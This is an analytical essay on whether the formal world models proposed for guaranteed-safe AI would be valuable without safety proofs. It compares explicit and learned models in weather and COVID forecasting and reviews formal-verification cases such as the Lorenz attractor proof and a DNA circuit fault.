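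Modellers can update the range as data arrive, but how much it narrows depends heavily on whether they assume a constant growth rate. Say officials count cases on day 10 and conclude that the true number is between 350 and 450. If the growth rate is constant, it must be between about 12.5% and 15%, and the range for day 30 shrinks to between 4,300 and 9,100. If the rate can still move anywhere between 10% and 20%, the range is 2,600 to 24,600. People change their behaviour during an epidemic, so a safety engineer should be reluctant to assume a constant rate. A scientist might assume one to find out when it stops being true, so the two could want different models even though they have the same data.

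Asking a narrower question can work better than collecting more data. Suppose that closing schools for the whole 30 days would lower the growth rate by 5 percentage points, whatever the rate was to begin with. Closing them would then reduce the number of cases on day 30 by a factor of *e*^1.5, or about 78%. This reduction is the same across the whole range of growth rates, because the unknown rate cancels out when the planner compares the two policies. The planner can therefore estimate it without being able to predict the number of cases to within a factor of 20. If the effect of closing schools is itself uncertain, and lies between 3 and 7 points, the planner still gets a fairly precise answer, a reduction of between 59% and 88%.

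Scientists can also write a separate sound model for each hypothesis. If cases grow by 10% to 13% a day under one hypothesis and by 16% to 20% under a rival, the first allows about 2,000 to 4,900 cases on day 30 and the second allows about 12,200 to 40,300. A true count of 8,000 would refute both. This test is stricter than most statistical models offer, because a sound model includes every outcome its hypothesis allows. Even if the counts could be off by 20% either way, the two ranges would stop overlapping after about two weeks.

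Covering every outcome conflicts with comparing hypotheses only when a single model has to cover all the hypotheses at once. A safety proof needs only that one broad model, so a team working only on safety has no reason to write a separate model for each hypothesis. I expect scientists would get more from the modelling tools than from the models a safety project produces.

### Whether anyone can build the models

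Two critics doubt that good enough models of complex physical and biological systems are possible. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even complete rules would need starting data that nobody can collect. He supports the first claim with a 2022 simulation from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which followed one deliberately simple cell, made of two billion atoms, through 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. He supports the second with a Google project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

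Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is "partially unknown" as well as complicated. He thinks that proving a DNA synthesis machine's products are safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time analysing the threats directly.

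Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that most of these demands come from wanting precision. Nobody could predict how many times a particular person will cough after catching a virus. To guarantee that the virus can't infect people at all, she argues, a modeller could pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins (invented numbers), there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of chemistry but far less than simulating a body for years.

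The narrower question leaves out some dangers, such as the one Dickson points out: someone could also do harm by using a gene-editing tool to insert a DNA sequence directly into a human cell, which a check on viral entry would miss. Ammann concedes that her check would reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider defence she builds on it is too hard for current capabilities. Rejecting too many sequences is acceptable in a safety check but a serious drawback for a gene-therapy researcher, who needs to know which of the rejected sequences would be useful.

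Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, suggests a simpler design in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The synthesis machine would make only sequences that a biological safety board had already approved. This is probably the most practical of these designs, and it needs no model of human biology. Safety engineers save money by leaving out any science they don't need, so the cheapest adequate safety model may be the least useful to everyone else.

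Dickson's criticism is weaker against world models without proofs, because he mainly objects to the guarantees. He writes that the claims would be "much more reasonable" if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, and he accepts that engineers' simulations can supply such estimates for a bridge or a drone. But he adds that engineers more often base these estimates on past results than on models. This weakens the case for models without proofs, since a grid operator with 30 years of outage records may not need a model of why its cables fail. A model is more useful where there are no records, such as when the operator is planning a grid with far more solar power than any it has run.

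The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs but doubts that it will do much for modelling before superintelligence, since human experts have already put millions of hours into the same problems. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model, suggest changes and find counterexamples that expose gaps, while people check the result. Later evidence supports her view that AI can save labour. Her 2026 thesis cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But the AI was reproducing existing software. Someone modelling a cell has no finished version to copy, and writing the model faster does not supply the missing measurements.

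### Settled science and new science

ARIA's rules for choosing applications suggest that planning is a more natural use for the models than discovery. In the August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple listed seven criteria that a suitable area would probably meet. One was that the area be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulties should not come from a lack of scientific consensus or from phenomena that are hard to measure. He preferred problems where "there's just a lot of moving parts". Another was that the area be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions don't dominate the result.

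A power grid fits this description. Engineers know how current flows, but they can't easily work out what happens when several components fail together. A grid with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible combinations of three failures. Finding the one that would black out a city is valuable, even though it reveals no new law of physics. By contrast, a biologist who doesn't know which proteins cause a disease can't start from an agreed model, because the research is supposed to produce that model.

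A third criterion was a "need for high trust", which meant that unreliability was keeping AI out of the area. This steered ARIA towards applications where a proof would add the most value. A field whose practitioners would use an uncertified model was a weaker candidate for ARIA, but it may be a better place to look for world models that are useful without proofs.

Even so, the areas ARIA was exploring included epidemiology and climate and weather prediction, especially for comparing interventions. Weather is the standard example of a system that is sensitive to starting conditions. Epidemics depend on how people behave, and Ammann considers the approach less suitable when individual behaviour doesn't average out over large numbers.

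Part of the explanation may be that predictability depends on the question as much as on the field. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. An error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 0.8 degrees after six days, when the forecast is still useful, and 12.8 degrees after two weeks, when it no longer is. Measuring today's temperature ten times more accurately would extend the useful period by less than a week. A question about average rainfall over a decade is different because answering it doesn't require predicting the weather on a given day.

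Ammann's 2026 thesis adds ecology and macroeconomics, and includes fields with "uncertain causal structure", most of which the 2024 criteria would have excluded. This is still an ambition, because ARIA has cancelled its planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity first.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and the dangers of advanced AI when they discuss importance. Supporters of stand-alone value could make a similar mistake by using grid planning to show that the models are feasible and disease or climate to show that they matter. The case for each field has to show both. Grid planning currently has a stronger theoretical case than disease or climate, because the science is settled and the savings could still be large.

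### What would have existed anyway

A useful model adds little if somebody else was about to build it. In a 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple gave similar reasoning for no longer wanting to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. He expected many of the capabilities it would have developed "to come online soon by default". He was talking about AI capabilities, not models of grids or epidemics, but if general-purpose AI makes formal models easy to write, grid operators and health agencies may write their own.

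His reply was to put more effort into the shared toolkit, because he thought better AI systems would make it more valuable. That argument is reasonable for a common language, which many organisations could use but none has much reason to pay for. It is less convincing for any single model.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

*additional value = yearly benefit × chance of adoption × years gained*

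Suppose a model would save £200 million a year once in use, in line with the "hundreds of millions of pounds per year" that Dalrymple originally wanted from an application area. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that operators adopt it, and that without it an equally good model would arrive two years later. Its expected additional value is then 200 × 0.1 × 2, or £40 million. If the alternative would take five years instead of two, the figure is £100 million. An advocate who ignored both the chance of adoption and the alternative would claim £4 billion over a working life of 20 years.

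| Chance of adoption | Two years sooner | Five years sooner | Nobody else builds it (20 years of use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20 million | £50 million | £200 million |
| 10% | £40 million | £100 million | £400 million |
| 25% | £100 million | £250 million | £1 billion |

ARIA's whole programme has a budget of £59 million. At a 10% chance of adoption, one such model would cover that sum if it arrived about three years early. This comparison understates the programme's value in one respect, because the budget also pays for tools that could produce several models. But the formula also leaves out the cost of installing and maintaining the model and does not discount future savings, both of which make the programme look better than it should.

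The chance of adoption also tends to be higher where fewer years are gained. ARIA wanted areas that already had some working predictor or controller, and these usually have an organisation ready to use a better one. But that organisation is probably already paying for improvements, so the programme may gain only a year. Where no organisation is responsible for a problem, a model may have no competitors but may also go unused. In this example, a 30% chance of adoption with one year gained is worth £60 million, the same as a 2% chance with 15 years gained.

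Connecting existing models may avoid this trade-off. A health agency and a grid operator each have their own model and staff who use it, but neither has much reason to pay for a connection that shows how a lockdown would change electricity demand. Nobody else is likely to build the connection soon, and both organisations could use it. They would still have to translate their models into a common language and keep the translations up to date, which could cost more than the occasional lockdown forecast is worth to either.

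## Comparative tests: explicit models against learned ones

A joined model of an epidemic and a power grid is worth maintaining only if its explicit parts offer something that a neural network trained on the same data would not. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model many times, most thoroughly for weather. Nearly all the explicit models in these tests are physics-based or mechanistic, meaning that experts wrote equations for how air moves or how a disease spreads. These models lack the exact machine-readable meaning, the declared interfaces and the separate treatment of Knightian uncertainty that ARIA wants, so the tests are indirect evidence. The tests help us judge whether it is useful to write down how a system works, but hardly whether it is useful to do so in a formal language.

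### Weather forecasts against the European ensemble

The usual benchmark is the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step on a grid. ECMWF runs the model about 50 times with small variations, and the spread of this ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is. Developers of a learned system instead train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from the latest ones. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own predictions as input.

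GenCast, a learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, beat the European ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports this result.

The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome; lower is better. For an ensemble, it is the average distance between a member and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random. If two members predict 18 and 22 degrees, the ensemble scores 1 whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 22. A single forecast of 20 would score 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so spreading out the members improves the score only when the weather is uncertain.

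No instrument measures the whole atmosphere, so forecasts are scored against an estimate that a physics model produces from scattered observations. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) notes that the researchers scored GenCast against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, but scored the European ensemble against the centre's operational analysis. This makes the exact margin between them hard to trust. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used one analysis for all the systems. For temperatures near the ground three days ahead in 2022, an operational version of GenCast had a CRPS 17% lower than the European ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google system, had a CRPS 25% lower than the ensemble's.

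GenCast normally starts from a varied set of initial conditions, but this variety matters less than one might expect. *GenCast* (2023) reports that the model wins on 97% of the CRPS targets when it starts from a single state.

ECMWF now runs its own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the physics model. A single-forecast version entered service in February 2025, and an ensemble followed in July. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, say AIFS runs ten times as fast as the physics model. According to Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, its medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower. For rain, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra notice. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to make them too weak.

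The physics ensemble still has some advantages. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that the learned ensemble improved on the physics ensemble by up to 25%, but the physics ensemble was better at predicting wind speeds near the ground when they checked both against weather stations. The learned ensemble also predicts traces of rain in deserts where none fell. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps, both ensembles predicted too little, and the learned one predicted even less than the physics one. This may be partly because the learned ensemble uses a coarser grid, of about 30 km compared with 9 km.

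On average accuracy, then, explicit physics has lost to training on data.

### Where the training data come from

The learned systems still depend heavily on the physics model. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) explains that ECMWF trained its learned ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and starts every forecast from the physics-based ensemble's initial conditions. ERA5 comes from an older version of the same physics model.

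This dependence is visible when ECMWF changes the physics. After one upgrade altered the soil moisture in the starting data, the learned system produced patches of rain far from any real weather system, which staff nicknamed "rain pox" (ECMWF, 2026). A larger upgrade in May 2026 would also have made the existing learned ensemble worse, so ECMWF released a retrained version the same day.

Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) had only five months of prototype data for the retraining they describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. In parts of the Arctic, where the upgraded physics represents snow on sea ice differently, temperature errors against the centre's own analysis rose by 30%. The learned ensemble still generally beat the physics model there when the team checked both against observations.

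An explicit model can therefore forecast less accurately than a learned one and still be valuable for turning patchy measurements into a complete record. A good grid or hospital model might do the same where sensors are sparse. In weather, this role may shrink, because Wessel and colleagues point to the first learned systems that forecast directly from observations. The usefulness of explicit weather models also doesn't add to the stand-alone value of guaranteed-safe AI's models, since weather services built theirs for their own reasons.

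### Record-breaking weather

Physics-based models should have an advantage over learned ones in conditions that the training data don't contain. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, comparing three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a record whenever a grid cell passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. Over land in 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could set records in many neighbouring cells.

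The learned models mostly beat HRES over all days, but they did worse than HRES on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though each place's previous record loosely limited what they could forecast there.

Part of the gap arises because each learned model in this test gives a single number, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a day has an even chance of reaching 30 or 40 degrees, the average is 35, which would not break a record of 38. A physics run simulates one possible outcome, so it sometimes reaches 40. Scoring only the days when a record fell favours such a run, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by also scoring the cases where the forecast broke the record, and HRES still scored better.

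Zhongwei Zhang, who led that study, then took part in one that reached a more mixed result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models for 2022, using the same grid, the same truth and the same records. Their error rates for heat, pooled over forecasts of one to ten days, imply these counts for every 100 records that occurred:

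| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally beat the learned models when the researchers scored only the records that occurred. It did much worse than them at longer lead times under a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. After the researchers corrected each model's systematic errors, HRES no longer had a consistent lead, and all the models contained roughly similar information about extremes.

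The better forecast then depends on the user. HRES catches about 26 more records than Aurora but raises about 88 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. A hospital that can open a cool room cheaply would choose HRES, while a factory that has to shut down might choose Aurora. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result for AIFS, which was more valuable than HRES where protection was expensive relative to the loss.

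Ensembles avoid some of this difficulty because they give probabilities, and each user can decide how high a probability justifies acting. Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the two learned ensembles scored 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ones. A planner who treated the physics ensemble's range as a sound over-approximation of the possible temperatures would often have been wrong about record heat.

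The team fixed much of the problem with a simple correction. Using two years of past forecasts, they fitted six numbers for each grid cell and lead time to shift the physics ensemble and adjust its spread. The share of records above every member fell to between 9% and 16%, although the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores. Most of those misses therefore came from bias and misplaced confidence, which the team corrected using data. A formal world model would also have to avoid these errors.

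These results cover one variable in one year, and they depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. When checked against ERA5, the operational learned ensembles no longer consistently beat the physics ensemble. They beat it again when checked against data from 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of the records were still hotter than every member forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

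Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models do better on record-breaking events, but only a handful of the 73 studies they reviewed address such events, and they left out preprints such as the one by Wessel and colleagues. The advantage of physics-based models now looks doubtful for heat, but it is better supported for cyclone intensity and the strongest storm winds.

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by removing events from the training data. Messori and colleagues describe an experiment in which FourCastNet, a learned model, was trained without strong tropical cyclones and then predicted Category 5 storms poorly. But learned models forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, though it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this case, and the likely explanation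 is that similar storms had occurred elsewhere in the world. A network can predict an event that is new to one region if its training data includes the same kind of event elsewhere.

### Combining physics and learning

Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids. Most of these hybrids use a trained model to correct a physics forecast. One neural network cut wind-gust errors by 47% compared with the regional physics model it corrected. For weekly forecasts, a statistical correction applied to both ECMWF's physics model and AIFS won the centre's 2025 real-time competition, ahead of six operational centres and uncorrected AIFS.

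Other hybrids use a learned model to forecast the large-scale weather around a region and a detailed physics model to calculate what happens inside it. For the floods in North China in July 2023, this extended the lead time of useful warnings of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5. The learned model gave a better forecast of the surrounding weather but lacked the detail that the physics model supplied.

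NeuralGCM is a single model that solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. Wessel and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because its grid is coarse and it doesn't predict near-surface temperatures. They could test it only on temperatures higher in the atmosphere.

Hybrids provide the strongest evidence from weather forecasting for keeping explicit physics. However, many of the studies compare a hybrid with an uncorrected physics model, which shows that learning from data improves the physics model but not how much a purely learned model would gain from added physics. The hybrids' developers also connected each pair of models by hand. A formal modelling language might make this easier, but none of these experiments tested that.

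### COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected competing US forecasts in a common format. In April 2020 it started collecting forecasts of deaths, and teams later added weekly case forecasts for all 3,143 US counties, as *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes. The hub included forecasts from more than 100 models, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*.

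*Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* sorts such models into three types. Mechanistic models represent transmission explicitly, usually with stocks like the *S*, *I* and *R* in the hospital example. Statistical models fit patterns in the data, and hybrids do both.

Modeling transmission explicitly gave no obvious advantage in short-term forecasts. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* compared predictions of total deaths one week ahead. Between August and December 2020, a time-series method that averages several forecasts had the lowest median error of 30 models. The Hub's own ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, was at or near the top.

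The task suited extrapolation, though. If 200,000 people have already died and 5,000 more die in the next week, a forecast of 4,000 new deaths is wrong by 20%, but the forecast of total deaths is wrong by only 0.5%. A model can predict total deaths well even if it captures little about transmission.

The same study checked how often the forecast intervals contained the outcome. A 95% interval should miss about one outcome in 20, with half the misses above the interval and half below. The ensemble came close to its target in May and June. In the later period, most models' intervals were unreliable.

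This supports Ammann's and Dalrymple's interest in representing uncertainty more honestly, but the weighted interval score, which forecast hubs use, penalizes wide intervals. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* breaks the score into the width of the intervals plus penalties for predicting too much or too little, so lower is better. For a single 95% interval, the usual formula is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Suppose one team predicts 900 to 1,100 deaths and another predicts 700 to 1,300. If 1,000 people die, they score 200 and 600, and if 1,150 die, they score 2,200 and 600. If those are the only two outcomes, the second team has the better average score only when 1,150 people die in more than one week in five.

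Simulated outbreaks allow a more controlled comparison. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* used Covasim, a simulation of individual people, to generate varied epidemics, then tested 14 forecasting models on predicting hospital cases 7 and 14 days ahead. No model was consistently best, and each ranked first at some points and last at others. The mechanistic models did not dominate, even though all the data came from a mechanistic simulation, which might have helped them.

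Recent data may matter more than the right form of model. According to the 2020 comparison, one possible reason for weak case forecasts is that many models took so long to run that they missed the latest figures. Faster software could reduce that delay, whether or not it was formal.

### Building models faster

Tools that make explicit models easier to build could make them worth having even if they forecast no better than learned ones. DARPA's ASKEM programme (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling) set out to provide such tools. According to DARPA's *automating scientific knowledge extraction and modeling*, scientists' usual methods lose track of the inputs, assumptions and choices behind a model. DARPA hired several teams to work on composing and comparing models, including the Topos Institute, which later built CatColab (DARPA, 2022), so ASKEM is closer to ARIA's approach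 than any weather forecast is.

Joshua Elliott, the programme manager of ASKEM's smaller predecessor, ASKE, said that its tools made it 50 times faster to add dimensions and states to an existing epidemic model than the best manual methods, and 8 times faster to create a new model in a different field. Space Daily's *Leveraging AI to accelerate development of scientific models* reported both claims.

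The 50-fold figure is plausible for that task, because stratification means a modeller doesn't have to write out every new stock and flow. Formal structure could account for a large saving there. But ASKE also developed AI tools for finding and linking information in scientific papers, and we can't tell from one overall figure how much the formal structure and the tools each contributed.

Speeding up one step may also save little time on the whole project. If a team spends 500 hours on a model, including 50 on extending it, then making the extension 50 times faster saves 49 hours, or about 10%. The rest of the time goes on tasks such as finding data, estimating parameters and checking the results with experts.

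During the pandemic, the company Galois worked with government officials to adapt national epidemic models to local data, so that planners could see which model best estimated the demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. DARPA (2021) reported this as a success for ASKE, but an example the funder chose is weak evidence of how planners would have managed without the tools.

The public evidence for ASKEM itself is weaker still. JoVE's *AI tools aim to speed up outbreak modeling*, a machine-written summary, claims that researchers can now build transparent, editable models of viral spread in days. A convincing evaluation would give two groups of modellers the same outbreak and data, let only one group use the tools, and ask independent experts to check both sets of models for errors.

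### Scientific models written by AI

Since 2025, several research groups have had language models write scientific models as code. Many use probabilistic programs, which describe how hidden causes produce the data, and general-purpose software then infers those causes from the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls probabilistic programming languages a natural fit for AI scientists, because an AI system can rewrite a hypothesis as easily as any other code and then compare the versions.

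One way to compare programs is by marginal likelihood, the probability a program gives to the observed data, averaged over its possible parameter values. Suppose a rigid program gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,000. A flexible one gives them 1 in 100 at its best settings, but only one setting in 20 is that good and the others give almost zero. Its average is therefore about 1 in 2,000, half the rigid program's. The flexible program scores lower because it spreads its probability over many outcomes that didn't happen, which is also the scientist's objection to broad safety models.

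*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) presents ModelSMC, a search method built around this kind of comparison. ModelSMC tries to infer the unknown mechanism from the data, using a language model to propose candidates written as simulator programs that people can interpret. Methods of this type keep a population of candidates, give more weight to those that explain the data well, and then alter them to produce the next generation. Because the framework describes the search explicitly in probabilistic terms, existing mathematical theory can be applied to it.

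*RefineStat* (2025) reports that unaided language models often write probabilistic programs with the wrong meaning. Some of these programs crash. Others run but encode the wrong statistical model and exaggerate the uncertainty, which is harder to notice than a crash.

RefineStat restricts a small language model to writing programs that make statistical sense, then runs standard diagnostic checks on the result. If a program fails, the system replaces the part that states prior beliefs or the part that links causes to data, and tries again. This is fairly close to Ammann's proposal that AI should draft models and software should check them for consistency.

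In these designs, the language model may contribute ideas that would otherwise take an expert's time, the data a way to choose between them, and the structure a way to catch errors and keep the comparison fair. Running the same search with and without the checks would measure what the structure contributes. But ordinary probabilistic programming may provide enough structure. Neither ModelSMC nor RefineStat needs a common language for every kind of model, and neither depends on safety proofs.

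### Interventions that nobody has tried

A forecast score measures how well a model predicts a system that people leave alone or manage in the usual way. That suits weather forecasting, because forecasters can't change the weather. Planners often want to know what would happen if they did something new, such as closing schools or building a power line, and two models with the same forecast score can predict opposite effects.

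Suppose the number of infectious people is growing by 15% a day, continuously compounded. In model A, new infections add 25% a day and recoveries remove 10%. In model B, infections add 35% and recoveries remove 20%. Both models fit every past case count equally well. The government then considers a policy that would halve the rate of infection:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the policy | 25% − 10% = 15% a day | 35% − 20% = 15% a day |
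| Growth under the policy | 12.5% − 10% = 2.5% a day | 17.5% − 20% = −2.5% a day |
| Infectious after 30 days, starting from 1,000 | 2,117 | 472 |

The epidemic keeps growing in model A and dies away in model B. More case counts from before the policy could not show which model is right, and neither could a neural network trained only on those counts. But people stay infectious for an average of 10 days in model A and 5 days in model B, and doctors can measure this. A study of a few hundred patients could show which model is right before any schools close. An explicit model can use that measurement because it has a parameter for the infectious period. This is a real advantage over a pure forecaster, but the Forecast Hub's scores could not measure it.

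A mechanistic model can lose this advantage if its mechanism is wrong. For example, the policy might not halve infections if people simply meet somewhere else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that a probabilistic program can predict the outcome of interventions, but the prediction is only as good as the program's assumptions about what the intervention changes. A learned model may also do well if its training data include the same policy elsewhere, as with the storms that resembled Dubai's. When no such data exist, a trial in one region is the best test of either kind of model. In this example, the trial would take about two weeks, by which time model A predicts 1,419 infectious people and model B predicts 705.

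## Case reports: what formal analysis of a model has found

Formal analysis works out what a model implies, so unlike forecast scores and trials, it can expose a mistake before anyone has collected any data. Four projects, in mathematics, molecular engineering, aviation and particle physics, help show whether it catches errors that simulation and careful reading would probably miss. All four use narrow proofs, so they support the claim that world models would be useful without the safety proofs only if such narrow proofs remain feasible.

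### The Lorenz attractor

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into chaos while simulating weather on an early computer. In 1963 he published a system with only three variables:

- d*x*/d*t* = σ(*y* − *x*)
- d*y*/d*t* = *x*(ρ − *z*) − *y*
- d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − β*z*

With the usual values of the constants σ, ρ and β, simulated trajectories settle onto a butterfly-shaped strange attractor and move around it without repeating. Simulation can't prove that the attractor exists, because a trajectory that looks chaotic might eventually fall into a very long cycle. Stephen Smale included the question of the attractor's existence in his list of 18 problems for the next century. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Warwick Tucker solved it by computer, using a carefully bounded version of Euler's method.

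Euler's method moves a system forward in short steps and treats the rates of change as constant during each step. Tucker combined it with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Together they produce an enclosure, a set that contains every trajectory from a given range of starting points.

Suppose a solver is given the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, with *x* starting anywhere between 1 and 2. A step of 0.1 multiplies *x* by 0.9, giving a range of 0.9 to 1.8. Calculus shows that this falls short of the true value by at most 0.01, so the solver widens the range to 0.9 to 1.81, which contains the true range of about 0.905 to 1.810. The calculation covers infinitely many starting values, and it remains valid despite rounding errors as long as the computer rounds both ends of the range outwards.

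To prove a claim about all future time with a finite computation, the analyst picks a region on a surface that trajectories keep crossing, covers the region with small boxes, and follows each box until it crosses the surface again. If every box lands inside the original region, trajectories that start there will keep returning to it forever.

Researchers had found the attractor by simulation nearly 40 years before Tucker's proof, which confirmed what the simulations had shown without correcting it. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) presents very precise simulation as an answer to Smale's problem. It reports reliable Lorenz trajectories over 1,000 units of time, confirmed by calculations with 800 digits. So many digits are necessary because small errors grow by a factor of roughly 10³⁹⁰ over that time. But an accurate trajectory shows only one path over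 a finite time, and Smale asked about the attractor as a whole.

A computer-assisted proof also depends on the program being correct. Fabian Immler's 2018 dissertation addressed this with a verified solver for Smale's problem, so mathematicians no longer have to take the solver's code on trust. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) cites the dissertation.

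Such proofs remain rare. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) reports only two computer-assisted proofs of comparable chaotic attractors in differential equations. The Shimizu–Morioka system, the case study in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026), also has three variables.

### Why enclosures swell

An enclosure tends to grow faster than the set of trajectories inside it. In the example above, a carelessly written program might calculate *x* − 0.1*x* by subtracting one range from the other, as though the two could vary separately. The result, 0.8 to 1.9, is wider than the starting range even though the trajectories have moved closer together. After ten such steps, the range is more than 2.5 wide, while the real spread is under 0.4. Writing the step as 0.9*x* solves the problem here, but equations with several variables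 rarely simplify so easily.

With two or more variables, a box can also grow when the system turns it. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides 1.41 times as long. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but if the program draws a new upright box after every turn, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square. With *n* variables, one turn can lengthen the sides by a factor of up to √*n*, which is 2 for four variables and 10 for a hundred. Better solvers reduce this growth by letting the box turn with the trajectories.

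Chaotic systems also stretch the real set of trajectories, so the solver has to split large boxes into smaller ones. Cutting each side into ten pieces makes 1,000 boxes for the three variables of the Lorenz system, a million for the six stocks of the hospital model and 10¹⁰⁰ for a power grid with 100 variables. The same growth occurs in reachability analysis of power systems.

Analyzing the grid in parts could help. If it splits into 20 parts with five variables each, the parts need only 2 million boxes in total. But the analyst then has to bound whatever passes from one part to another, and loose bounds widen the enclosure of every part they affect.

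### A fault in a DNA circuit

Analysts don't need boxes if a system has finitely many states and a computer can visit them all. Lakin, Parker and colleagues did this for DNA circuits in *Design and analysis of DNA strand displacement devices using probabilistic model checking* (2012). In these circuits, a loose strand binds to a larger complex and pushes another strand off, which can then trigger the next complex. A transducer gate uses such reactions to turn one signal strand into another. The team joined two gates, the first meant to turn signal X0 into X1 and the second to turn X1 into X2.

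The circuit has finished when no more reactions are possible. The team required every possible final state to contain the output X2 and no other strand or gate that could still react. They also checked that at least one sequence of reactions led to such a state.

The researchers described the molecules in DSD, a programming language for DNA circuits. Software translated the description into a list of reactions, and then into a Markov model, in which a state records how many molecules of each kind are present and each reaction happens at random at a known rate. The program PRISM explored every state the circuit could reach.

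PRISM found two final states, one of them wrong. The two gates shared a DNA sequence, so a strand released by the first could set off the second too early. X2 still appeared, but parts of the gates remained unused. PRISM also produced the series of reactions that led to the fault and calculated that the fault would occur half the time. The team gave each gate its own sequence, and the corrected circuit passed both checks.

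The checks were fast, but the number of states grew quickly when the team put several copies of the faulty pair in the same solution:

| Copies of the pair | States | Seconds for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57,188 | 4 |
| 5 | 284,641 | 26 |
| 6 | 1,160,292 | 145 |

Six copies start with only 54 molecules. Even if each further copy only tripled the number of states, 16 copies would have nearly 70 billion states.

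Luca Cardelli, a co-author, had already described the fault in 2010 after tracing the reactions by hand. Lakin and colleagues say that such faults are hard to find with simulation tools, which is true if one checks only the output, since it looks right either way. But a simulation that also counted leftover gates would show the fault in half its runs, so the chance of missing it in ten runs is less than one in a thousand. The formal analysis therefore caught the fault mainly because of its precise definition of a finished circuit, which a simulation could also have used.

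The example also shows that checking parts separately can miss faults. A faulty gate passes when PRISM checks it alone, because the fault appears only when two gates share a solution. Anyone who builds a large model from parts that others have vetted could run into the same problem.

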